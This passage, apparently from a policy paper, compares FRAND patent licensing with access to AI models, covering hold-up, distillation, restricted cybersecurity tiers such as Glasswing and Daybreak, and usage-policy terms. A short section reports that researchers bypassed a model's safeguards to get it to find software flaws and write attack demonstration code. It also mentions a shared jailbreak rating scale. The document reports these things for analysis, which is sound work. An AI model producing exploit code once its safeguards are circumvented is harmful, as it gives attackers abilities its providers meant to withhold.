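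The Court of Appeal also noticed that large patent owners such as Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital had generally got better terms from Apple than small ones, after allowing for the number of patents, though Huawei and LG were exceptions. The court inferred that Apple's negotiating strength had led some owners to accept less than a fair price. The Supreme Court agreed that Apple's approach tended to produce terms that weren't FRAND. Qualcomm told the Supreme Court in a submission that the Framework was part of a long campaign to push royalties down. Qualcomm has an obvious interest in saying so, but the judges based their own conclusions on Apple's licences.

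The trial judge regarded some of this conduct as unavoidable in any tough negotiation, as MLex reported, and accepted Apple's licences as the result of proper bargaining. The Court of Appeal thought this didn't settle whether the price was FRAND, because even lawful bargaining can produce a price that isn't.

In an earlier appeal in the case, Apple wanted to see the court's terms before deciding whether to accept them, and to keep selling iPhones in the meantime. According to JD Supra, the court refused because allowing this would encourage hold-out. Apple eventually committed to the licence the court would set, but at the end of 2026, seven years after Optis sued, there was still no final price.

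### A supplier that needs no court order

An API customer couldn't delay as Apple did. A phone maker that refuses a licence can keep selling working phones until the patent owner persuades a judge to stop the sales, whereas an API provider can reject the next request from a customer that refuses to pay. The customer in the first example of API prices, which spends $1.2 million a month, might leave two invoices unpaid, but the $2.4 million it owed would be an ordinary bad debt. A FRAND-style duty for models would therefore need few of the rules that courts have developed against hold-out.

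Hold-up is a greater danger, and Qualcomm's chips are a closer precedent for it than Optis's patents. Qualcomm could pressure Apple without an injunction because it could withhold chips that Apple needed and couldn't make in time. Qualcomm's FRAND commitment on its patents didn't oblige it to supply those chips.

Lemley and Shapiro's formula can be adapted to a startup that depends on one provider's model. V becomes the advantage of that model over the next best one, C the cost of rewriting and testing the product for another model, and L the sales lost during the switch. The important difference is in θ, the patent holder's chance of winning in court. It becomes 1 because a provider can end the service without proving anything, unless the contract prevents it.

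With the same values as before, the provider could charge $1.45 per unit on top of its costs, twice what the patent owner got. The corresponding benchmark is 50 cents, because the provider's claim to the model isn't in doubt:

| The startup's position | Charge above cost |
|---|---|
| Immediate cut-off, full cost of redesign | $1.45 |
| Enough notice to avoid losing sales | $1.00 |
| Enough notice, and a product already tested on a second model | $0.60 |
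| Free and instant switching | $0.50 |

The third row assumes that earlier testing cuts the cost of redesign from $1 to 20 cents. A notice period gives the startup time to redesign, as a delayed injunction does for a manufacturer. In this example, the notice period removes less than half of the overcharge, and earlier testing removes most of the rest.

A provider that sells at public list prices can't easily charge more to only the customers who can't leave. If it raises the list price by 20 percent, the customers who can leave may do so. It has more freedom with large customers, whose discounts it negotiates individually. It can wait until a startup has built its product and then offer a smaller discount at renewal. It can also single out a customer by giving it poor service, which is harder to detect.

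The fear of hold-up can do damage even if the provider never raises a price. Suppose a startup could spend $5 million on features that work only with one model and would bring in $8 million. If it expects the provider to demand half of that revenue afterwards, it expects to lose $1 million, so it doesn't build the features. The provider then misses out on its $4 million. In the formal model that accompanies Besanson and Celani's proposal, application makers similarly put less effort into their own part of the product when the provider gives them worse service.

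A provider might thus gain from a binding promise not to exploit its customers, since they would invest more in its model. But it would have to make the promise before they invested, because once they depend on the model, the promise costs the provider money and brings in little new business from them.

### What could keep a provider in check

Switching providers is the strongest protection if the customer prepares for it. A startup that sends a tenth of its requests to a second provider learns what breaks and can move the rest more quickly. But its engineers have to maintain two versions, which costs money, and the startup may have to give up features that only one model offers.

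A second provider also needs spare capacity. If a large coding tool moved all its traffic overnight, the new provider might not be able to serve it, especially when every provider is short of computing power. And a customer gains little from moving if the other providers impose the same terms.

Long contracts are the traditional answer to hold-up. A company that builds a factory next to a coal mine signs a twenty-year contract for coal, because it can't move the factory if the mine raises its price. Coal is as useful in year twenty as in year one, but a contract for a particular AI model can lose its value within months. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its best model after 75 days. A startup with a three-year right to that model at a fixed price might spend most of the term using a model inferior to OpenAI's best.

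The contract could instead cover the provider's best generally available model, but the provider decides which model that is and what to charge for it. In a more useful contract, the provider would promise access to each new version on the day other customers get it, a fixed discount from the list price and several months' notice of termination. The parties could still disagree, for example, over whether a model available only to selected customers counts as a new version.

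Providers also have reason to want long contracts, because customers can hold them up. Suppose a provider rents computing power for three years to serve one very large customer. The customer could then threaten to leave unless it got a lower price, and if it did leave, the provider would still owe the rent. A contract that makes the customer pay for reserved capacity even when it goes unused protects the provider, and in return the customer can ask for a guaranteed price and priority. A startup without a predictable budget can't make that commitment.

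Reputation protects smaller customers when other customers can see what happened. The Windsurf cut-off alarmed many other startups. If a provider earns $5 billion a year from its API and extracts an extra $3 million from one locked-in customer, it loses money overall if the news reduces its revenue by even a tenth of a percent, or $5 million, for a year. That risk strongly deters a public cut-off, but is a much weaker deterrent against slow service that nobody can prove or a smaller discount that stays confidential.

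The deterrent also depends on the provider wanting future API customers. If it expects its own coding agent to earn more than all the independent tools together, it may accept the damage. A legal duty would be most useful in that case, and it could begin with a minimum notice period.

### Distillation as a form of hold-out

A provider can stop serving a customer, but it can't take back what the customer has already learned from its model. A company that uses distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, on a large scale may get much of the benefit of the provider's research without paying for it. Patent owners accuse manufacturers of doing the same with patented technology.

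On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In November, Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

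The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is independent, and the models' performance can't settle the question, because distillation, original research or both could explain it.

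AI providers have an economic complaint that closely resembles patent owners'. At $40 per million output tokens, a competitor could buy 10 billion tokens, or about 7.5 billion words, for $400,000 and train on all of them. The provider may have spent billions of dollars on the model that produced them. Barnett and O'Connor argue that companies that can't collect royalties will stop sharing technology through standards and keep it for their own products. Similarly, an AI provider that couldn't protect its research might offer its best model only in its own applications.

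A manufacturer accused of hold-out is using technology that the patent owner has promised to license, so the two are arguing about the price. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, haven't promised anyone a licence to train competing models, and they try to prevent it through their terms. A court that applied FRAND reasoning would first have to decide whether a competitor was entitled to such a licence.

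A phone maker that holds out pays nothing for the patents, whereas a company that distils a model through a paid account has paid the normal price for every token. The provider objects to what the company did with the answers. A patent also binds everyone who uses the invention, even those who never dealt with its owner, while a provider's terms bind only those who accept them. If a customer publishes the model's outputs and another company trains on them, the provider may have no contract with that company to enforce.

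There is also no obvious way to calculate what a distiller owes. A court can multiply a royalty by the number of phones sold, but it would have a much harder time determining how much of Kimi's ability came from an American model, how much from public data and how much from Moonshot's own work. The provider's practical remedy is to end the distiller's account, which prevents further copying but doesn't affect the model already trained.

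Distillation may even reduce hold-up. Moonshot and Alibaba have both released strong open-weight models. If distillation brings such models closer to the best closed ones, it lowers V, the advantage a provider can charge for. An effective ban on distillation would protect the leading providers' investment, but it could leave an independent coding startup with fewer alternatives when its discount came up for renewal.

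## Restricted models and capability tiers

A capability tier is a model or set of abilities that a provider offers only to some classes of customer. A provider might restrict its best model this way if it worries about what customers could do with it. An equal-treatment rule has to allow some tiers, because some customers could use certain abilities to cause harm, but it also has to prohibit providers from calling a model dangerous just to keep it from competitors.

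Some tiers exist only because some customers will pay more for a better model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three models, including the flagship, Sol, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and the cheapest, Luna, at $1 and $6. Customers choose between such models by paying, so there is little reason to apply a FRAND-style duty. When a provider restricts a model because it is dangerous, paying shouldn't be enough to get access, and the provider may also require an application. But a provider that only wants an advantage over its rivals could use the same application form and give the same safety explanation.

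One restriction can also serve several purposes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets the two companies make money from hacking abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

Patent licensing offers little guidance on who should get access to restricted models, because courts have had little reason to decide when danger justifies refusing a licence. An owner that has made a FRAND commitment has to license every maker of compliant products, and a radio patent has no dangerous version to reserve for trusted phone makers. Refusing a licence also wouldn't keep the invention secret, because the patent is public, whereas a provider that refuses access to a model does withhold its capabilities.

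### From chosen partners to government lists

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company wouldn't put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model.

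OpenAI answered in May with Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as more open than Glasswing but still carefully gated. Everyone could use GPT-5.5, and verified defenders got a version that refused less security work. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, who attack a client's systems to find weak points.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, on June 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

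Both models were offline within days. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

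On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, also described customer-by-customer approval. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies with no law, process or oversight.

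These restrictions were brief. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. OpenAI got clearance for a general launch in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026).

On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the full story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One unnamed source said that programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partners. Another said that a new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of access. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and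 scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The official's denial was about releases in general, so it doesn't quite contradict a claim about partner lists. But it is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when one company had just obeyed a binding order and the other had held back its flagship because the government asked.

### Access in December 2026

The federal rules remain unclear. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework under which companies show the government powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that lower-cost open models would be exempt. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s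 New De Facto AI*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. They also can't easily tell whether the government still approves partner lists.

The companies' own rules are clearer. On October 6 Anthropic replaced the invited list with a programme that security teams can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels, all of which include the current restricted model, Mythos 5.2:

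| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | organisations and individuals | no default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | authorised simulated attacks | organisations | up to 75 | 2 weeks, now slower because of demand |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | organisations | up to 25 | none |

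Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, and the US government helps review every new application at that level. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

OpenAI has a similar structure. In August it divided Daybreak into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for riskier testing, and offered its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber model only in the Red tier (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*).

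Price no longer explains why Anthropic has a restricted tier. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 and $125 per million tokens once partners had used their free credits. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40, the same as for the public Fable 5.2, and says the two are the same underlying model. To admit another security team, Anthropic has to vet and monitor it and change what the model will do for it. This makes the restricted tier more like a patent licence than ordinary API access is, because the provider is mostly granting permission.

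### Measuring how exclusive a tier is

Besanson uses two numbers to describe a tier. The capability gap, τ, compares the restricted model with the best one that any customer can buy:

**τ = (capability of restricted model − capability of public model) / capability of restricted model**

If the restricted model scores 80 on a set of security tasks and the public model scores 60, which is 25% lower, τ is 0.25. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't get the restricted model. In Besanson's model, a provider that competes with its customers gains more from holding them back as either τ or κ rises, provided the other isn't zero. Besanson's discrimination condition requires the product of τ and κ to exceed 0.2.

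For Mythos Preview in April, Besanson put τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95, which gives a score of 0.24 to 0.38. This κ can't be right, because it would mean that about 15,000 of Anthropic's 300,000 or more business customers had access. Besanson counted about 12 partners, which makes κ more than 0.9999.

The correction hardly changes the score, but it exposes a weakness in the measure. When Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, κ was still above 0.999. Suppose only 100 companies in the world need a model for testing power grids, and the provider admits 95 of them. κ would still be about 0.9997, even though nearly every company that needed the model had access. A better measure would be the share of customers with a comparable need who can't get access, though someone would have to decide which customers have a comparable need.

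The capability gap, τ, depends on whether safeguards are on and which tasks are tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so without safeguards τ is zero. If Fable's safeguards blocked half of the security tasks that Mythos can complete, τ would be 0.5. On a test of scientific research, where safeguards rarely intervene, Mythos scores 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, a gap of less than 0.01. A regulator should test the public model with its safeguards on, because that's what the excluded customer gets, and should use tasks from that customer's work.

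Besanson also argues that the advantage from a restricted model lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, because competition among public models doesn't erode the advantage. But a rival can still build a comparable model. Eighty days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Sol was also restricted that day, but it was cleared for general sale within two weeks. Even a few months' advantage can matter a great deal to a security company trying to win customers.

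### Whether Glasswing passed the tests

Besanson's first three pillars cover service quality, routing and non-discriminatory terms. The fourth applies when a provider gives some classes of customer a better model than others. The provider must publish its reason before it enforces the restriction. It must admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and can't exclude competitors for commercial reasons. It must also publish the technical conditions for a wider release and review them periodically. A genuine safety restriction that meets these conditions is presumed lawful.

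Besanson concluded that Glasswing met all three conditions in April 2026. Anthropic had explained its purpose, included direct competitors (Google and Microsoft), and committed to a wider release once it had adequate safeguards.

The finding about the published reason is sound. Anthropic described the danger on the first day and gave examples, although a company could meet this condition just as easily with a well-written excuse.

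The finding about membership is much weaker. Besanson calls Microsoft a direct competitor in foundation models, but says elsewhere in the paper that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own. Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to include them. OpenAI wasn't a launch partner. It could have been one of the 40 or so organisations Anthropic didn't name, but nothing in the announcement suggests it was.

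Glasswing did not include everyone with a comparable need. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented at first, although hospitals already needed secure software in April. The announcement also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

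The conditions for wider release were vague. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards and would test them on a less capable model first, but it gave no required test result and no schedule for reviews. On June 2 it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 a week later, which a customer who had read the June 2 statement could hardly have planned for.

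Glasswing was still probably a genuine safety measure. Access grew from about 50 organisations to 200 in eight weeks, the public got a version of the next model, and since October any security team has been able to apply. A company using danger as a pretext would have had little reason to move so fast. Starting small also made sense because each new participant is another account that an attacker might steal, and software maintainers can fix only so many flaws at once. But as Besanson words the conditions, Glasswing met one and fell short of two. The membership condition would work better if it let a provider admit customers in stages, under published criteria and with a date for the next stage.

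Besanson's designation rule also has a gap here. Anthropic's vertical integration score for cybersecurity is 0.30, below the 0.5 threshold, so under a strict reading the fourth pillar wouldn't bind Anthropic for the programme that inspired it. Besanson addresses this with a "conditional" designation, to be reconsidered at each release.

That score may also be out of date. Claude Security, Anthropic's own tool for scanning code, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Outside security companies can also build products on Mythos, but Anthropic has to approve each product and doesn't yet accept any that let customers prompt the model directly. These limits may be sensible, but Anthropic would have to apply them to Claude Security to show that they aren't a way of protecting it from competition.

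### A rival, a hospital and a foreign bank

Suppose OpenAI asked for access to Mythos 5.2 to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT's systems. Anthropic chose most of its June partners because an attack on them could affect more than 100 million people. Besanson reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, so OpenAI would easily qualify. Anthropic could object that OpenAI might study the model or train on its answers. It could also object that OpenAI has strong security models of its own and needs Mythos less than a water company does. The second objection is stronger, but it fails if Mythos can find flaws that OpenAI's models miss, because refusing access would leave ChatGPT's users exposed to those flaws.

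One possible compromise is what Anthropic calls a managed service in its rules for security firms. The firm's staff run Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed, so the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. OpenAI could hire such a firm to fix the flaws without being able to experiment with a rival's model. It might not like this, since Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default, and that data would include OpenAI's code. A fair rule could let Anthropic refuse direct access only if it allowed a managed service, with limits on who sees the data.

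A small hospital with one IT manager, for example, can use a public model to review code and patch known flaws. If Claude blocks it from checking whether a flaw in its patient records system is exploitable, the hospital can apply for Defense Access, which has a target response time of two days. It has to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, it also needs phishing-resistant authentication and can't use long-lived keys.

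A large bank has to meet the same requirements, but it has a department to handle them. Lowering them for the hospital would be a mistake, since a thief who took over its account would get the same abilities. The hospital would do better with a managed service too. In patent terms this is "access to all", which is enough here because the hospital only needs its software repaired. It would still have to pay the security firm, so a provider that wanted to treat small customers fairly could reserve some of its free credits for firms that serve them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and its other early participants.

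JPMorganChase was a Glasswing partner from the start, which makes a foreign bank's need easy to compare. A Frankfurt bank with equally important payment systems would have lost Mythos 5 in June, and American organisations would have regained it first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users, which would also affect American banks with foreign staff. In December the Frankfurt bank can apply for Defense Access like anyone else. But Anthropic requires Specialized Access for test attacks on critical systems, including transfers between banks, so the US government would help decide whether a German bank could run one.

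A FRAND-style duty can't require a provider to break an export control, and it should excuse a refusal that a binding order compels. Voluntary government requests are harder to handle. If OpenAI had refused the bank access to Sol in June, it could have pointed to the government's request. The government could have replied, as the White House official did in July, that the companies make these decisions, and the bank would have had nobody to hold responsible. A duty could fix this by excusing only refusals that follow written orders. A provider that followed an informal request would then have to defend the safety reason for its refusal as its own.

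### Who could judge a safety reason

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much damage it prevents. Besanson formalizes this in a short appendix, where E is the expected damage from releasing the model to everyone and G is the fraction of that damage the restriction prevents. (The printed formula adds the remaining damage to social welfare instead of subtracting it, apparently by mistake.) If E is $10 billion and G is 0.6, the restriction prevents $6 billion of damage and is worthwhile if it does less than that much harm to customers and competition. The provider can only estimate E and G, and outsiders don't know either.

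The order against Fable 5 suggests a more practical test, which is whether weaker models can do the same things. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the public models could check it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and said that practically nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order.

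An evaluator could assess a provider's own restriction by comparing the restricted model with one that anyone can download. If the restricted model completes 80 of 100 attack tasks and the downloadable model completes 78, the restriction probably prevents little. If the downloadable model completes only 20, the provider has a strong case for restricting its model. The evaluator could publish the scores without publishing the attacks. It would also have to check which tasks make up the difference, because two attacks on a power grid could matter more than the other 78.

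The evaluator needs access to the restricted model, enough experts, and no stake in the result. CAISI has the access and the experts. It tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the ban, so it would sometimes have to judge its own department's decisions.

Other AI companies have the expertise but also the wrong incentives. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A court or regulator could use those criteria but shouldn't let the same companies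 apply them, because a few large firms that agree on what is too dangerous to sell could also agree to keep newcomers out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the unpublished federal framework, which big companies had read while open-source developers were mostly left out.

An independent testing body would be the best choice. Anthropic suggested in April that one might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Until such a body exists, the provider should have to prove the danger, since it has evidence that the excluded customer lacks. If it won't show that evidence even to an evaluator bound to secrecy, a court could reasonably treat the restriction as commercially motivated.

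### Models that no customer can use

A provider can avoid all these tests by not offering the model to anyone. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for several weeks before announcing Glasswing. If it had never offered the model to customers, Besanson's fourth pillar wouldn't have applied, because the pillar covers differences between classes of customer. The measures would still have shown a restriction, though, because κ is 1 when every customer is excluded.

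A patent owner that hasn't promised its invention to a standards body can generally keep it for its own products. One argument for giving AI developers the same freedom is safety. A model in training may have dangerous abilities that nobody has tested yet, and requiring its developer to sell access at that stage would be reckless.

A model that a provider uses only internally can still give it an advantage over its customers. The provider's engineers could use the model to improve their own coding tool months before independent toolmakers got a model as good. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would treat the provider's coding division as a customer, but it would be a stretch to say that a company discriminates among customers when its engineers use an unfinished model at work.

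A workable rule would require equal access once the provider starts selling something that runs on the model. If Claude Code subscribers got a model that the API didn't offer, independent coding tools would have a good claim to equal access, subject to the same vetting. They wouldn't have that claim if Anthropic's engineers used the model only to write Claude Code. This rule would leave the provider a real head start, but a regulator could enforce it without inspecting every experiment.

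The duty also mustn't make a limited release less attractive than no release. By June, Glasswing's first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If admitting them had immediately obliged Anthropic to admit every other organisation with a comparable need, Anthropic might have kept Mythos Preview to itself, and the partners would have had to find the flaws without it.

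## Usage policies as licence terms

A company that gets access to a model must still follow the provider's usage rules. FRAND applies to such rules as well as to price, because ETSI asks patent owners to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory "terms and conditions". If FRAND covered only price, an owner could offer a fair royalty but undermine the licence with another term, such as a ban on selling phones in Europe.

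### How courts judge terms other than price

The best-known dispute over such a term concerned the territory a licence covers. Patents are national, so Huawei argued in *Unwired Planet* that an English court could make it pay only for British ones. Unwired Planet had 276 declared patents and applications in 42 countries, 29 of them British, and Huawei made only about 1 percent of its relevant sales in Britain. The trial judge nevertheless held that only a worldwide licence would be FRAND, and his ruling was upheld on appeal.

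The UK Supreme Court relied mainly on normal industry practice when it upheld a worldwide licence in *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020). Every patent licence the two sides produced at trial was worldwide, though some left out a particular territory. The trial judge thought sensible companies would consider it "madness" to negotiate country by country. The justices inferred that ETSI wanted courts to draw on commercial practice.

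Many patents in a worldwide portfolio fail when challenged. In a related Chinese case, 14 of 15 patents turned out to be invalid or not infringed. The justices therefore thought it might be fair for a manufacturer to reserve the right to challenge important foreign patents and pay less if it won, but the likely change in the royalty would have to justify the cost of the challenge.

Cross-licences, in which two companies license each other's patents, are common in the industry, and ETSI lets owners insist on them for essential patents. An owner of radio patents that also demanded a licence to a rival's camera patents would be using the standard to get something unrelated to it.

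A field-of-use limit restricts a licensee to certain uses of an invention. In *General Talking Pictures* (1938), the US Supreme Court enforced one against a company that supplied cinemas with amplifiers from a manufacturer licensed only for private uses such as home radio. Those patents carried no FRAND commitment. A patent owner that has made one can presumably still license its patents separately for phones and cars, but it has to license them for both if both follow the standard.

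Some licences also let the patent owner suspend them if the licensee sues the owner. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, allows this when the lawsuit concerns patents essential to its own standards. ETSI asks for irrevocable licences, so a patent owner could hardly justify ending a phone maker's licence over an unrelated dispute.

Courts have no single formula for judging these terms, but their reasoning and the standards bodies' rules suggest asking whether a restriction has a legitimate purpose, whether it applies equally to similar customers, and whether it is broader than its purpose requires. To treat customers equally, a model provider also has to apply the restriction to its own products.

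### What the policies contain

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only 6. All 30 developers banned illegal content and 26 banned disinformation, but only 7 expressly mentioned weapons. Sixteen barred customers from building a competing service, and another six barred them from training other models on the outputs.

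Some of these rules could shut out most of an industry. Nine startups banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying, and bans on surveillance could exclude spyware companies. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ruled out operating heavy machinery, which Klyman points out could cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands.

Anthropic now puts more emphasis on how customers use its models than on who they are. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, doesn't exclude any industry as such. An arms manufacturer can use Claude for its payroll but not to design a missile. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the policy no longer has a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns and no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy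 update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, though the company also added controls for physical machines that Claude operates. OpenAI reportedly loosened its own policy in January 2024 by deleting a ban on "military and warfare" uses.

The clauses that matter most for a FRAND-style duty are bans on harmful uses, limits by country or ownership, conditions for sensitive sectors, and bans on building competing models.

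### Harmful uses

A usage policy that bans writing malware or designing bombs plainly has a legitimate purpose. The owner of a radio patent has no control over what people discuss on their phones, but a model provider would be producing the malware on its own machines, and no sensible duty to provide access would require it to do that.

Equal treatment is harder to check. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government customer if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. A police force and an advertising agency aren't similar customers, so they may need different rules. But if Anthropic offered one police force better terms than another, the second might never find out, because such contracts are often confidential.

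The provider's software can also be stricter than its policy. Anthropic permits security tests that a system's owner has authorised, but its automatic safeguards may still block them. A court that read only the policy would miss this restriction.

People disagree most about lawful content that a provider would rather not produce. Anthropic bans sexually explicit material in its own apps as well as through the API, so the ban doesn't favour its own products. Klyman warns that broad bans on content about sex and drugs can also block useful work, such as advice that makes drug use less dangerous. One could argue that a company controlling an important service shouldn't judge its customers' lawful business, just as a telephone company doesn't. The provider can answer that its model would write the content, whereas a telephone company only carries other people's words. The provider's argument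 is stronger as long as the customer can find another suitable model, which open-weight models make likely.

### Countries and owners

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to use the API only in line with a separate policy on supported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its limits to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. By contrast, the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE could both claim patent licences under promises made to ETSI.

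Sanctions and export controls require some of these limits, but Anthropic chose to adopt the ownership rule and defended it partly on security grounds. Security is a legitimate purpose, and Ramzanali and Rajan's sample statute would also let providers refuse companies that foreign adversaries control. But the rule is broad enough that a Singapore accounting software company with a Chinese parent loses access just as an AI laboratory would.

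Anthropic could reply that it can't reliably tell the two apart. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its regional limits. The alleged fraud is a good reason to distrust what customers say about themselves, but it also suggests that the limits mostly stop companies that obey them. A narrower rule could let the accounting company apply for access if it proved who owned it and accepted closer monitoring.

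### Conditions for sensitive sectors

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets conditions on advice and decisions in 11 areas, including medicine, law, insurance and hiring. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic has tried to keep this rule narrow. For example, an insurer can pay a claim in full without a review, but a partial payment needs one because a mistake could cost the policyholder money.

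Usage policy conditions make equal treatment difficult because they apply to whoever submits the request. A startup with a symptom checker needs a clinician to review each diagnosis, but someone who asks Claude about the same symptoms may get an immediate answer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice despite restrictions on such uses in providers' terms.

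Suppose a clinician costs $120 an hour and takes five minutes to review each answer. Each review costs the startup $10, so a patient who asks four questions a month costs it $40 in reviews alone, twice the price of a $20 chatbot subscription. The provider can fairly say that a general chatbot isn't a medical service and that its users know they are talking to AI. That argument would no longer hold if the provider launched its own health product, and a FRAND-style duty should then require the same review for that product as for the startup's.

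### The ban on building competitors

Anthropic's API customers may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service", train competing models or resell access without approval. Anthropic (2024) used nearly the same words in its terms for customers on Google's cloud, but left out resale. Henderson and Lemley quote narrower clauses from the other two leading providers, OpenAI (March 2023) and Google (May 2024), which barred customers from developing competing *models*. OpenAI still had a restriction of this kind in late 2026.

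The difference matters a great deal to an independent coding tool, which competes with Claude Code but isn't a model. Read literally, Anthropic's clause prohibits every such tool that runs on Claude. Anthropic evidently doesn't read it that way, since it supplied Cursor for years and its terms expressly let customers build their own products on Claude. But the clause gives it a reason to cut off any of these tools when it chooses. A FRAND commitment requires patent owners that make phones to license other phone makers, and a clause like this would defeat that purpose, so a FRAND-style duty should strike it out.

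The ban on training competing models is easier to defend. Anthropic argues in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* that a model trained on Claude's answers may lack Claude's safeguards, and that the company can't see how anyone uses such a model. It also objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors.

Henderson and Lemley call terms that prevent competition "noxious as a matter of public policy". They point out that providers trained their own models on other people's content, generally without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. American courts are more suspicious of a company that makes customers promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a software company had misused its copyright by barring licensees from developing competing software for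 99 years.

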